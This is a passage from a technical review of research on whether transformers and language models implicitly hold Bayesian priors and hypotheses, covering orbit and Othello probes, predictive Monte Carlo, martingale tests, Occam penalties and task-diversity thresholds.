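4. Check whether the copies make similar predictions for inputs in similar states, and different predictions for inputs in different states.

The experiment used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The fine-tuned networks often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

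In a second test, the researchers looked for the law itself, in which force is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. They fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force, then searched with software for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The task was possible, because a simple nearest-neighbour method with access to the true state led to the correct law all five times.

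A light planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so no network could infer that mass from positions alone. This test allowed for that by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary within a system. Retraining on pairs of bodies with similar masses didn't help much either. It gave a force proportional to m₁/exp(r), which at least falls with distance.

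The researchers repeated the probe with a marker moving along a line of five positions and with the board game Othello. They compared five types of network, including an LSTM. The scores below run from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). "Same" measures how similarly the network treats inputs in the same state, and "different" measures how well it separates inputs in different states.

| Network | Line, same | Line, different | Othello, same | Othello, different |
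|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

After training on Othello games, the transformer was no better at treating identical boards alike and worse at telling different boards apart, although its top choice of move was legal 99.9% of the time. This seems to be partly because it grouped boards by their legal next moves. It separated two different boards less well when they allowed the same moves (0.46) than when they didn't (0.63).

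But the Othello network had learned something about the board. After fine-tuning on more data, it judged which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that started from random weights. So the probe is better evidence of what a network generalises from most readily than of what information it contains.

### Replies to the orbit result

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure to how the original experiment represented space. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so at the start of training the network's representations of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal values, recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A network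 that represents positions imprecisely will have difficulty computing distances, and therefore forces.

Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. With 100 past positions, the network encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the force better than the shape, and the R² for the force rose to about 0.999. Shortening the architecture's context length therefore moved training from something like Kepler's solution to something like Newton's. The Keplerian networks made better long-range predictions.

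This result fits the architecture-as-prior account well, but it is weaker evidence that a network discovered Newton's law. For a short time step, a planet's next position is roughly twice its current position, minus its previous one, plus a term proportional to the force. Predicting the next position from just two positions is therefore nearly the same task as calculating the force. The sun's mass was also fixed, whereas it varied in the original experiment. Liu and colleagues looked for forces inside the network but didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so the two results don't contradict each other.

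*From Observation to Insight* (2026) draws a harsher conclusion, that models often fail to learn the real mechanism at all, however good our tools for interpreting them. That seems too strong for this case. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives positions on an ellipse directly, so a short program for the training data needn't include force. But this doesn't fully explain the network's behaviour, because it generalised differently for two planets in nearly the same state, which are also at nearly the same point on nearly the same ellipse.

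The researchers also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without changing their weights. In each prompt, they gave 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the values at the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor. These models date from 2025 and the test covered only five solar systems, so the results are weak evidence about current models. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa asked only whether models had made the leap from prediction to understanding so far, not whether they could.

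### From training to reading a prompt

Feder and Urbanke separate two problems. The first is learning, over many training sequences, how to forecast a whole family of sources, and the architecture's prior governs how hard this is. The second is working out which source produced the current sequence, and its difficulty depends on the prior over sources that the network has learned from its data.

In one experiment, two networks of the same design were trained on coin tosses. The first was trained on coins whose chance of heads was either 0.2 or 0.8, and the second on coins of every bias. On new sequences from the first kind of coin, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The exact Bayesian calculation gives a difference of 2.290 bits. Because the networks had the same design, the difference must have come from the training data.

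Training as search can therefore explain how a network came to have a prior over sources. But it can also produce a network that has no hypotheses left to choose between. The modular-addition network and the coin networks are both products of a search through weights. The modular-addition network runs the same algorithm on every pair of numbers, and no prompt will make it multiply instead. The coin networks are also single functions, but their forecasts shift with the evidence as if they were weighing different biases.

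A trained model computes one function, and it can't compute the others its architecture could express unless someone changes its weights. Any hypotheses that a prompt selects among must therefore be represented within that function. Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that a close match between a model's predictions and those of Bayesian inference doesn't show that the model represents such hypotheses.

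## Can the hidden hypotheses be read back from a model's predictions?

The add-one rule from the coin example, (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), has no list of biases, but we can recover a prior from it by using its forecasts to generate tosses. We draw the first toss from its forecast of 1/2, add the result to the counts, draw the next toss from the new forecast, and repeat for thousands of tosses. The share of heads settles near some value, perhaps 0.31 in one run and a different value in the next. Over many runs, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is the uniform prior over biases. The spread is even because the rule makes every possible number of heads in n tosses equally likely, with probability 1/(n + 1) each (1/11 for ten tosses).

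A predictor that lists no hypotheses can still imply a distribution over them. If a language model implies one too, researchers might be able to recover that distribution from the model's predictions, without looking inside the network.

### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A sequence is exchangeable if shuffling the observations never changes its probability. Under the add-one rule, heads-heads-tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the other two orders of two heads and one tail also come to 1/12. A rule that gives a 2/3 chance to whatever came up last doesn't produce exchangeable sequences, because it gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 1/9 but heads-tails-heads only 1/18.

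De Finetti's theorem, which came up earlier, says that an unending exchangeable sequence behaves exactly as if someone had first drawn a hidden parameter and then generated every observation independently from it. For n coin tosses with h heads,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ π(p) dp,

where p is the hidden chance of heads and π is the implied prior. In a single unending run, p is the share of heads in the long run.

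This result can fail for a finite sequence. Suppose a bag holds one red ball and one blue ball, and we draw both, one at a time. Red-blue and blue-red are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable, but two reds can't happen. No mixture of coins matches this, because any mixture that gives red half the time would produce two reds at least a quarter of the time.

### Predictive Monte Carlo

The statisticians Sandra Fortini and Sonia Petrone introduced a sampling method based on this idea in 2020, and Aswadi and colleagues applied it to what they call Bayes-filtered transformers. These learn, like the prior-data fitted networks described earlier, from data generated by randomly drawn tasks. The method, predictive Monte Carlo, uses only the network's next-token forecasts:

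1. Give the network a prompt, such as a series of coin tosses.
2. Draw the next toss from its forecast, add it to the prompt, and repeat for several hundred tosses.
3. Compute the parameter from the completed sequence. For a coin, this is the share of heads.
4. Go back to the original prompt and do it all again, many times. The collection of values approximates the implied posterior.

Starting from an empty prompt gives the implied prior instead.

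The researchers first tried this on a small transformer trained on flips of coins whose biases were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They gave it 32 flips containing 5 ones and 27 zeros. The exact posterior is Beta(6, 28), whose parameters are the counts of ones and zeros, each plus one. Its density is proportional to p⁵(1 − p)²⁷, where p is the probability of a one, and it has a mean of about 0.18 and a standard deviation of about 0.064. They had the network continue the prompt for 450 flips, 1,000 times. The resulting histogram tracked Beta(6, 28) closely, and the histogram from the empty prompt tracked the uniform prior.

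The method has to cut the continuation short because it can't be infinite. This does little harm here, since an exact Bayesian forecaster stopped at the same length would produce a standard deviation of about 0.062.

### Why matching forecasts is weak evidence

Researchers usually try to find out what a network has inferred by comparing its predictions with those of a candidate Bayesian model. Aswadi and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead. The task is to predict a number y as a weighted sum of two inputs with unknown weights. The only observation is that inputs (1, 1) gave y = 1, so the weights add up to about 1.

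One forecaster has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior on the weights, and its posterior is a single hump centred on (0.5, 0.5). The other has a "spike-and-slab" prior, under which some weights are likely to be zero or close to it. Its posterior favours one input having nearly all the effect but is evenly split over which one, so it also averages (0.5, 0.5). When the inputs are (1, −1), the first forecaster predicts a y near 0, while the second gives equal probability to a clearly positive y and a clearly negative one, which average to 0. A researcher who compared only the mean predictions would find them identical and conclude that the forecasters had the same posterior.

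Comparing full next-token probabilities helps with this example but not with coins. The forecast for one toss depends only on the posterior's mean, so very different posteriors can give the same forecast, as with the earlier 0.669.

Predictive Monte Carlo is built from forecasts, so the forecasts contain the information needed to identify a posterior. That information is in how the forecasts would change over many possible futures, not in any single forecast.

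### Urns, regression and Markov chains

The main experiments used three kinds of task, each with its own way of computing the hidden parameter:

| Task | Hidden parameter | Computed from the completed sequence by |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing balls of 12 colours from an urn | The share of each colour | Counting colours |
| Linear regression with 8 inputs | The 8 weights | Least squares |
| A Markov chain with 10 states | A 10 × 10 table of transition probabilities | Counting moves between states |

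In a Markov chain the next state depends on the current one, so order matters and de Finetti's theorem doesn't apply. A related theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman covers sequences whose probability depends only on the starting state and the number of each kind of move, provided the chain keeps returning to every state. The hidden parameter is then the transition table.

Aswadi and colleagues trained each network on a fixed set of tasks, for example 8 urns, 8 sets of regression weights or 4 transition tables. The implied priors matched these sets. When a prompt came from one of the training tasks, the implied posterior also matched the exact Bayesian posterior over the set, though less closely for Markov chains. The match was perhaps looser there because a transition table has 90 free parameters and the network had only about 100,000 weights and biases.

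Prompts from unfamiliar tasks gave similar results for urns and Markov chains, but not for regression. There, the recovered posterior matched neither the exact posterior over the 8 training tasks nor the one over all possible weights. Either the network's predictions for such prompts reflected some other posterior, or its continuations broke the conditions that the method relies on, in which case the histogram wasn't a posterior. The researchers say they don't know which explanation is right.

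One urn result supports looking beyond single forecasts. As the number of training urns grew, the posterior shifted from the memorised set towards all possible urns (the task-diversity threshold, discussed in the next section). But next-ball forecasts on the same 16-ball prompts didn't show this shift.

### The martingale test

All of this used small networks whose designers knew the right prior. For a language model trained on internet text, nobody does, so the first thing to establish is whether it has a recoverable prior. Falck and colleagues, whose coin test appeared earlier, were checking a condition that any exchangeable forecaster must meet, the martingale property:

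P(xₙ₊₁ = z | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(xₙ₊ₖ = z | x₁, …, xₙ) for every k.

If observations are exchangeable, the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for a later one given the same data, because swapping the two does not change their joint probability.

The add-one rule passes the test. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, its forecast for heads is 0.75. Adding a simulated head to the data, which happens 75% of the time, raises the forecast to 10/13. Adding a simulated tail, which happens 25% of the time, lowers it to 9/13. The weighted average of the two new forecasts is again 0.75.

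Falck and colleagues motivate the test with a drug trial of 100 patients. The company has results for half the patients and asks a language model to simulate the rest before deciding whether to stop the trial early. If the simulated patients shift the model's forecast on average, the model is making up evidence, which the researchers call "introspective hallucinations".

They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though not every model on every task. They checked whether the average of the invented observations drifted, and whether an invented observation was as strongly related to distant later ones as to near ones. In each case they compared the model's results with the range a reference Bayesian forecaster would produce.

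The coin results already described were the most favourable. In a second task, the models saw 100 numbers from a bell curve centred on −1 and invented 50 more, and every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. A third task described 80 patients in words, with the disease affecting 70% of those with a symptom and 30% of those without it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed this task when they invented 40 more patients.

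A different prior is unlikely to make the models' results look better, because switching to a very different prior barely changed the reference range with 50 real tosses.

They also used continuations to measure uncertainty about a fair coin, much as predictive Monte Carlo does. This uncertainty should shrink at a known rate as the model sees more real tosses. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few tosses. Mistral 7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer, and had also done best on the martingale test for the coin. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse.

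This makes it hard to recover priors from language models, because the method needs long continuations and models tend to fail on those. If a model has a 1% chance of going astray at each toss, it will do so in 22% of 25-toss continuations and 63% of 100-toss ones. Short continuations are too noisy to use instead. In 25 generated tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads typically varies by about 10 percentage points through luck alone, more than the roughly 7 points of uncertainty about the coin's bias that remain after observing 50 tosses.

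### Bayesian on average?

Chlon and colleagues, whose reply appeared earlier, propose averaging a model's forecasts over many orderings of its examples. They prove that the expected loss from using one random ordering splits in two:

average loss of a single ordering = loss of the averaged forecast + cost of ordering,

where each loss is the excess over the Bayesian forecast, and the last term is never negative. Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 0.75, and a model gives 0.70 for one ordering and 0.80 for another. The averaged forecast is exactly right, so its excess loss is zero. A single ordering costs about 0.01 bits on average, all of it due to order.

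The measured differences are small. The researchers trained small transformers on coin tosses with five ways of representing position, including none. Over 200 tosses, the averaged loss was about 0.002 bits per toss above a Bayesian reference, while the excess for the worst ordering they sampled was between 0.005 and 0.010 bits. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, averaging Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts over 16 orderings of the examples raised its accuracy only from 69.9% to 70.1%.

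They trace the effect to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that marks each token's position. When they changed the encoding inside Qwen2.5-7B to give every example the same position, its sensitivity to order on a Bayesian prediction task fell by a factor of 21, though its loss rose slightly. The small transformers without positional encoding showed no sensitivity to order, as their design guaranteed.

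This is a reasonable defence of language models as forecasters, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that a prior can be recovered, because a forecast that ignores the order of past tosses can still fail to be exchangeable. For example, a rule that gives 90% to whichever side is ahead and 50% when they are level depends only on the counts, so averaging over orderings leaves it unchanged. Yet it gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 4.5% and heads-tails-heads 2.5%, even though both have two heads and one tail, so no prior over coins can reproduce it. The rule exaggerates the overconfidence that Samanta and colleagues found in larger models.

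Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on the other side in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They attribute most of the deviations from Bayesian behavior they found with biased coins to poor priors rather than faulty updating. If that holds more widely, language models would have priors to recover, even if those priors are odd.

### Newer models

The models in the original martingale test are now very old. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a version of it on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, using multiple-choice questions. They had each model answer the same question repeatedly in one sequence, and read its exact probabilities for each option along the way. In their first example, Llama's average forecast drifted for about five answers and then stabilised. Showing the model a few of its own independent answers beforehand reduced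 the drift, and so did fine-tuning it to match its own later forecasts.

Kim and colleagues interpret this as a coherent belief that takes a while to emerge. The accuracy figures make that hard to accept when the model doesn't get the extra help. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama scored 78% when asked once, but only 50% when its answer came from a long run of repeated answers. If it settled on a belief, that belief was worse than the one it started with. The answers of a model that copies its recent ones would also stabilize, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average doesn't prove the martingale property.

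Two studies from October 2026 test related kinds of consistency. The martingale property is a case of the law of total probability, which says that a forecast must equal the average of the forecasts you would make after learning some further detail, weighted by how likely each possibility is. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) checked seven models against this law, using details such as whether a news source is careful. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its own weighted averages by only 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

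Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models for probabilities of related future events, such as a film's rating passing various thresholds. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the answers usually contradicted one another in more than half of the cases. Within a single conversation, contradictions fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. This is evidence against models using a single fixed set of beliefs for every prompt, and it suggests that any prior we recovered might apply only to one conversation. Five open models, including Gemma 4, also updated their probabilities badly when they had to answer immediately. Three of them could reason before answering, which closed most of the gap.

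The best models have therefore become fairly coherent, at least when they can reason in writing. The two leading models in Potash's study used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer. Neither study shows whether next-token forecasts from a single forward pass have improved as much. Predictive Monte Carlo samples from these single-pass forecasts.

### When there is no prior to recover

If a forecaster fails the martingale test, no prior over independent draws can exactly reproduce its forecasts. If the failure is mild, a researcher may still be able to recover a distribution. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (Battiston and Cappello, 2025) studies sequences whose drift fades away. Forecasts far into the future then approach those of a Bayesian posterior, but the forecast for the next observation can differ from them. A distribution recovered in this case wouldn't quite explain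 what the model predicts now.

If the drift never fades, there may be no well-defined prior. Predictive Monte Carlo will still produce a histogram, because any set of continuations has some share of heads. But the histogram could change with the length of the continuations, and it would be a mistake to call it the model's beliefs.

Passing the test isn't enough either, as *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) proves. Consider a forecaster that gives heads a 50% chance on the first toss, then 60% forever if that toss was heads and 40% forever if it was tails. Its forecasts never drift on average, so it passes. But it gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 12% and tails-heads-heads 8%, so it isn't exchangeable. From an empty prompt, half its continuations end near 60% heads and half near 40%, as they would under an even prior over two coins. By Bayes' rule, one head should raise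 the probability of the 60% coin from 50% to 60%, but after one head all of this forecaster's continuations end near 60% heads.

Aswadi and colleagues did not verify that their networks meet the method's conditions. They rely on the match with known priors and posteriors, which is convincing where it occurs. Even for TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network for tabular data, attempts to check one of the weaker conditions remain inconclusive because they require so much computation. Aswadi and colleagues leave open whether the method transfers to language models.

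Some researchers already use continuations in this way without settling the question. Jesson, Beltran-Vélez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, sampled completed datasets from Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B in place of posterior draws, and could tell fairly well which tasks the models could do. This result doesn't require the samples to come from a true posterior.

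A language model has no known prior to compare against, but its recovered prior and posterior can be compared with each other. A researcher could recover the prior from a prompt with no tosses, then use Bayes' rule to update it on some real tosses. They could then check whether the result matches the posterior recovered from the model's continuations of those tosses, a test the 60/40 forecaster would fail immediately.

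## Can a transformer pick the right family of hypotheses, and what if none is right?

Most of the tests so far used one family of hypotheses at a time, such as coins with different biases. Text mixes many families, so a network has to identify the family as well as the member. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) studied how well a transformer does this, and what happens when its training data didn't include the right family. They trained a network with 9.5 million parameters on about a billion sequences of numbers. Each sequence listed inputs and outputs of a single function, and the functions came from two families.

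A transformer trained on two families of functions predicted functions from either family almost as well as a model trained only on that family. But after training on straight lines and sine waves, it made erratic predictions for the sum of a line and a sine wave.

### Dense and sparse functions

In the main experiment, each input was a list of 20 numbers and the output was a weighted sum of them. In half the training sequences all 20 weights were non-zero (dense functions), and in the other half only two were (sparse functions). The researchers then gave the network 16 examples of a new function and asked it to predict the next output.

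Sixteen examples are more than enough to determine a sparse function, but too few to determine a dense one. In a sparse function, two of the 20 weights are non-zero, so there are 190 possible pairs. Two examples determine the weights for any given pair, and a third rules out the wrong pairs. A dense function has 20 unknown weights, which 16 equations can't determine. The examples give no information about four of the 20 directions, so even an ideal predictor's average squared error is a fifth of the output's variance.

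The network trained on the mixture did about as well as the dense specialist on dense functions and the sparse specialist on sparse ones. Each specialist did badly on the other's functions. Changing the proportions of the mixture made little difference, and even less as the number of examples grew. Network size mattered more, since networks with 0.2 and 1.2 million parameters did much worse on the sparse functions.

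Yadlowsky and colleagues also tried functions with other numbers of non-zero weights. With about four, the network's predictions fell between those of the two specialists. An exact Bayesian would have ruled out the sparse family here, because no function with two non-zero weights fits 16 noise-free examples of a function with four. The network may have done something like Bayesian averaging, treating the examples as slightly noisy. Its error was still about as low as the specialists'.

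### A line plus a wave

In the second mixture, the inputs were single numbers and the functions were straight lines or sine waves. The network predicted both correctly. When the researchers added a line and a wave, its predictions were reasonable if one of them dominated, but erratic if both contributed substantially. A network trained only on lines at least predicted something close to the line of best fit.

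The network also had trouble with extreme examples from a family it was trained on. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and at most about 100 of the billion sequences contained a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The network handled moderately unusual frequencies but failed on the extreme ones. Yadlowsky and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data covers than on any general ability to extrapolate.

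Their networks took real numbers directly as input. The researchers also tried to train a version that took tokens, as language models do, but couldn't reduce its loss much.

### Could a transformer run the explicit procedure?

*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proved that a transformer can pick the right family of hypotheses. The paper constructs transformers that run several statistical methods on the examples in a prompt and select one of the methods. In one construction, the network fits each method to some of the examples, tests it on the rest and uses whichever does best. This is very close to explicit model selection, done in one forward pass.

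The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training finds them. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, trained transformers selected well between regression problems with different amounts of noise, and between linear and logistic regression. But good predictions don't show that a network holds examples back for testing, because a Bayesian would also do well on these problems by scoring each class on all the examples and averaging.

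### Why the simpler class wins when both fit

Selection is harder when one class contains the other, because the larger class always fits at least as well. The Occam penalty can still make the smaller class win, as it did for the fair coin after 5 heads in 10 tosses. The penalty also applies when the classes differ in whether a toss depends on the previous one. In the simple class, every toss has the same unknown chance of heads. The complex class has two unknown chances of heads, one for tosses that follow heads and one for tosses that follow tails. The simple class is the special case where these two chances are equal.

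Suppose we score 20 tosses, ten after heads and ten after tails, with five heads in each group. The best fit in both classes is a chance of 0.5 throughout, so they fit equally well. The sequence's marginal likelihood under the simple class is 10! × 10!/21!, or 1/3,879,876. The complex class averages over each chance separately. Each group contributes 1/2772, the value for 5 heads in 10 in the earlier table, so the marginal likelihood is their product, 1/7,683,984. The data therefore favour the simple class by about 2 to 1. With 200 tosses divided the same way, the odds rise to 5.7 to 1.

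For a long sequence of T symbols, a standard approximation is

log p(data | class) ≈ log p(data | best member of the class) − (k/2) log T,

where k is the number of free parameters. If the simple class is right, the best fits are nearly equal and the second term decides. If only the complex class is right, its better fit gains a roughly fixed amount per symbol. That gain grows in proportion to T, while the penalty grows only with log T, so the complex class wins once there is enough data.

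Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested whether transformers follow this pattern. They trained small networks on three kinds of task and also prompted GPT-4:

| Test | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chains with 3 symbols | The next symbol depends on the last one | It depends on the last three |
| Regression with d inputs | Only the first d/2 inputs matter | All d inputs matter |
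| Grammars | Strings consist of the pairs "ab" and "ba" | They can also contain "aa" and "bb" |
| Boolean rules (GPT-4) | Copy the first bit | Take the majority of three other bits |

For the Markov chains, each training sequence came from a new random chain. Half the chains were order-1, where the next symbol depends only on the last one, and half were order-3, where it depends on the last three. After enough training, the network's forecasts on new order-1 sequences matched how often each symbol followed the previous one, and its forecasts on order-3 sequences matched how often each symbol followed the previous three.

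An order-1 chain has 6 free parameters and an order-3 chain has 54. With 300 symbols, the formula gives the order-3 class an extra penalty of 137 nats. This is too high, because the formula is meant for cases with plenty of data for every parameter, and each of the 27 groups of three symbols appears only about 11 times. But the order-1 class should still win easily.

In the regression test with d = 20, ten of the 15 examples are enough to determine the simple class's ten weights, which leaves five as checks. The complex class can also fit all 15, but in infinitely many ways. The simple class predicts the last five outputs exactly, while the complex class spreads its probability over a range of values, so the evidence overwhelmingly favors the simple class. The network's predictions were accordingly much closer to the simple solution. The researchers had started training on easier problems,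 which might have created this preference, but a network trained without starting on easier problems developed the same preference, much more slowly.

The grammar test gave a similar result. When the prompt contained only "ab" and "ba", the network's predictions closely matched those of the simple grammar, which never repeats a letter within a pair.

### Where the preference for simplicity comes from

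Deora and colleagues also trained networks on order-3 chains alone. Given an order-1 sequence, these networks kept using the frequencies for groups of three and showed no preference for the simpler explanation. The same happened in regression. So transformers don't seem to have a built-in preference for simple rules of this kind. They preferred the simpler explanation only when the training data contained both classes, as Bayes' rule would predict, since a prior with only one class gives them no alternative to choose.

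The network trained on orders 1 and 3 was also tested on orders it had never seen. It treated order-4 sequences as order-3, the closest class available. On order-2 sequences, its forecasts were about equally close to the frequencies for pairs and for groups of three. The order-3 class contains every order-2 chain, so with enough data a Bayesian who knew only orders 1 and 3 would settle on order 3. The network's behaviour on order-2 sequences therefore fits the Bayesian account less well.

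The GPT-4 result is the only one from a full language model, and I don't think it is strong evidence of an Occam penalty.

 

The researchers gave the model examples that fitted two Boolean rules, copying one bit and taking the majority of three, then an input on which the rules disagreed. Its top answer usually followed the copying rule, which is simpler. When only the majority rule fitted the examples, its answers agreed more with that rule. With five bits, there are five copying rules and ten majority rules, so if one of each fits the examples, the Occam penalty favours copying by only 2 to 1. That would be enough to determine the top answer, but so would a slight familiarity with copying the first item in a list. The test covered one pair of rules, with 50 prompts per condition, on a model that is now very old.

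### Three families at once

Feder and Urbanke, whose coin networks appeared earlier, also trained transformers on an equal mixture of three families of Markov chains with 64 symbols. In the first, each symbol stands for a pair of values, and each value follows its own chain. In the second, knowing what follows one symbol gives almost no information about what follows another. In the third, some symbols are common throughout the sequence, whatever comes before them. The ideal forecast is the posterior predictive over all three families.

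After four symbols, two four-layer networks had losses only 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits above the ideal. But at that point the networks had little evidence for choosing a family. Identifying one of three equally likely families takes 1.58 bits of information, and the first four predictions supply an average of 0.18 bits. The researchers followed the networks for 1,024 symbols but made precise comparisons with the ideal only for the first four.

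Even after seeing an endless sequence, a perfect forecaster can be unsure which family produced it. Many chains could have come from either the second or the third family, and Feder and Urbanke prove that some uncertainty between the two remains on average.

### Predicting how a network will fail

Feder and Urbanke also tested networks on sources outside the family they were trained on. They first calculated how well a Bayesian predictor limited to that family would do, then measured how well the networks did.

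In one test, they used networks trained only on the first family, where each of the 64 symbols stands for a pair of values (U, V). The correspondence between symbols and pairs was the same throughout training. For the test, they shuffled the symbols' labels. The sequences were just as predictable as before, but the two values read off from the labels no longer followed separate chains. A Bayesian who is certain that they do can only find the best-fitting pair of separate chains. Its extra loss per symbol, compared with a predictor that knows the source, approaches

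H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V),

where U′ and V′ are the next values and H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. The first two terms are the uncertainty about each value given only its own past. The third is the uncertainty about the pair given the whole current pair. The difference is the information that separate chains can't use.

For one set of sources, this limit was 2.237 bits. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian predictor's extra loss was 2.299 bits and a two-layer transformer's was 2.309. For a second set, with less predictable symbols, the limit was 0.966 bits, the Bayesian predictor's extra loss was 1.039 and the transformer's was 1.040. The losses were further apart earlier in the sequence. After 32 symbols, the two-layer transformer was 0.2 to 0.3 bits worse than the Bayesian predictor, though four-layer transformers closed most of that gap.

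In a simpler test, the researchers took the network trained on coins with a 0.2 or 0.8 chance of heads and gave it a coin with a 0.4 chance. After 102 heads in 256 tosses, Bayes' rule favours 0.2 over 0.8 by about 2 × 10³¹ to one, although both are wrong. The Bayesian forecast stays near 0.2, with an extra loss of 0.151 bits per toss, however many tosses follow. The network's extra loss was 0.130 bits per toss, so its error was similar but slightly smaller.

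A transformer's failure on an unfamiliar family, such as lines plus waves, isn't evidence for or against implicit hypothesis search. A Bayesian with a fixed space of hypotheses also fails when the truth lies outside that space, and so would a network that had memorised a few tricks. The size and direction of the error are more informative, and Feder and Urbanke predicted the size well.

Nobody has made such a prediction for the line plus the wave. If the examples are noise-free, they have zero probability under both families, and Bayes' rule produces no forecast. If we allow a little noise, the best-fitting hypothesis might be a rapid wave that happens to pass near the points, and that wave could also look erratic.

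### Solving tasks that were never in training

So far, the networks' hypotheses seem to match the families they trained on. But a network might have learned only the particular members of a family that it has seen. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested this by limiting the number of tasks. Each task was a set of eight weights, which the network had to infer from up to 16 noisy examples. The researchers drew M sets of weights at random and used only those throughout training.

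They compared the network with two ideal predictors. The first has a list of the M training tasks. It gives each one a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors on the examples) / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, and averages the tasks using these weights. This is explicit selection with a list of M candidates, and no predictor does better on the training tasks. The second predictor is ridge regression, which treats every possible set of weights as a candidate, with smaller weights more likely. It is the best predictor for new tasks.

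For example, suppose the training tasks are lines through the origin with slopes 1 and 3, σ² is 0.25, and the prompt comes from a line with slope 5. After the example x = 1, y = 5, the first predictor gives slope 3 about 26 billion times as much weight as slope 1, and its slope estimate can never exceed 3. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 5/1.25 = 4 after one such example and 50/10.25 = 4.88 after ten.

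With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor, doing very well on tasks it had seen and badly on new ones. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, and it crossed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training data per task brought its predictions closer to the first predictor's below the threshold and closer to ridge regression's above it, where the transformer also solved new tasks almost as well as possible.

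A network that had only a list of its training tasks couldn't have done this. With 32,768 training tasks, the actual network saw each one about 3,900 times, so a lack of exposure alone doesn't explain the result. It predicted slightly worse on its training tasks than the list would have, so it hadn't fully minimised its training loss.

Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from the optimal forecast for the training tasks. But ridge regression is also Bayesian, so the network still behaves as if it had a prior, one that covers more tasks than its training data. The networks that Aswadi and colleagues studied behaved the same way.

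The threshold depends on the network and how it is trained. A smaller network had a threshold of about 2,900 tasks. Stronger weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, while more layers or longer internal vectors raised it. Networks with more capacity to memorise needed a greater variety of tasks before they generalised.

### When networks memorise and when they generalise

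Oddly, training can produce a predictor that does worse on the training tasks than one that memorises them. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They studied urns, regression and a classification task, and compared each network with a "memorising" predictor, which covers only the training tasks, and a "generalising" one, which covers every task of that kind.

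With few tasks, the networks behaved like the memorising predictor, and with many tasks they behaved like the generalising one. With an intermediate number, they generalised early in training, then drifted towards memorising and lost their ability to solve new tasks.

On this account, training acts like a Bayesian comparison of the two strategies. Memorising has the lower loss, which counts for more as training data accumulate. But it is also more complex, because the network has to store every task, and this counts against it from the start. The generalising strategy therefore leads early on, and memorising overtakes it later. Adding tasks makes memorising more complex and also reduces its advantage in loss, because a long enough list of tasks covers the possibilities almost as well as a continuous range. The time before memorising takes over should therefore grow faster than the number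 of tasks, and the researchers found that it does.

As with the Markov chains, a better fit has to outweigh a complexity penalty. Here the data are the training sequences, and the candidates are whole strategies for reading a prompt.

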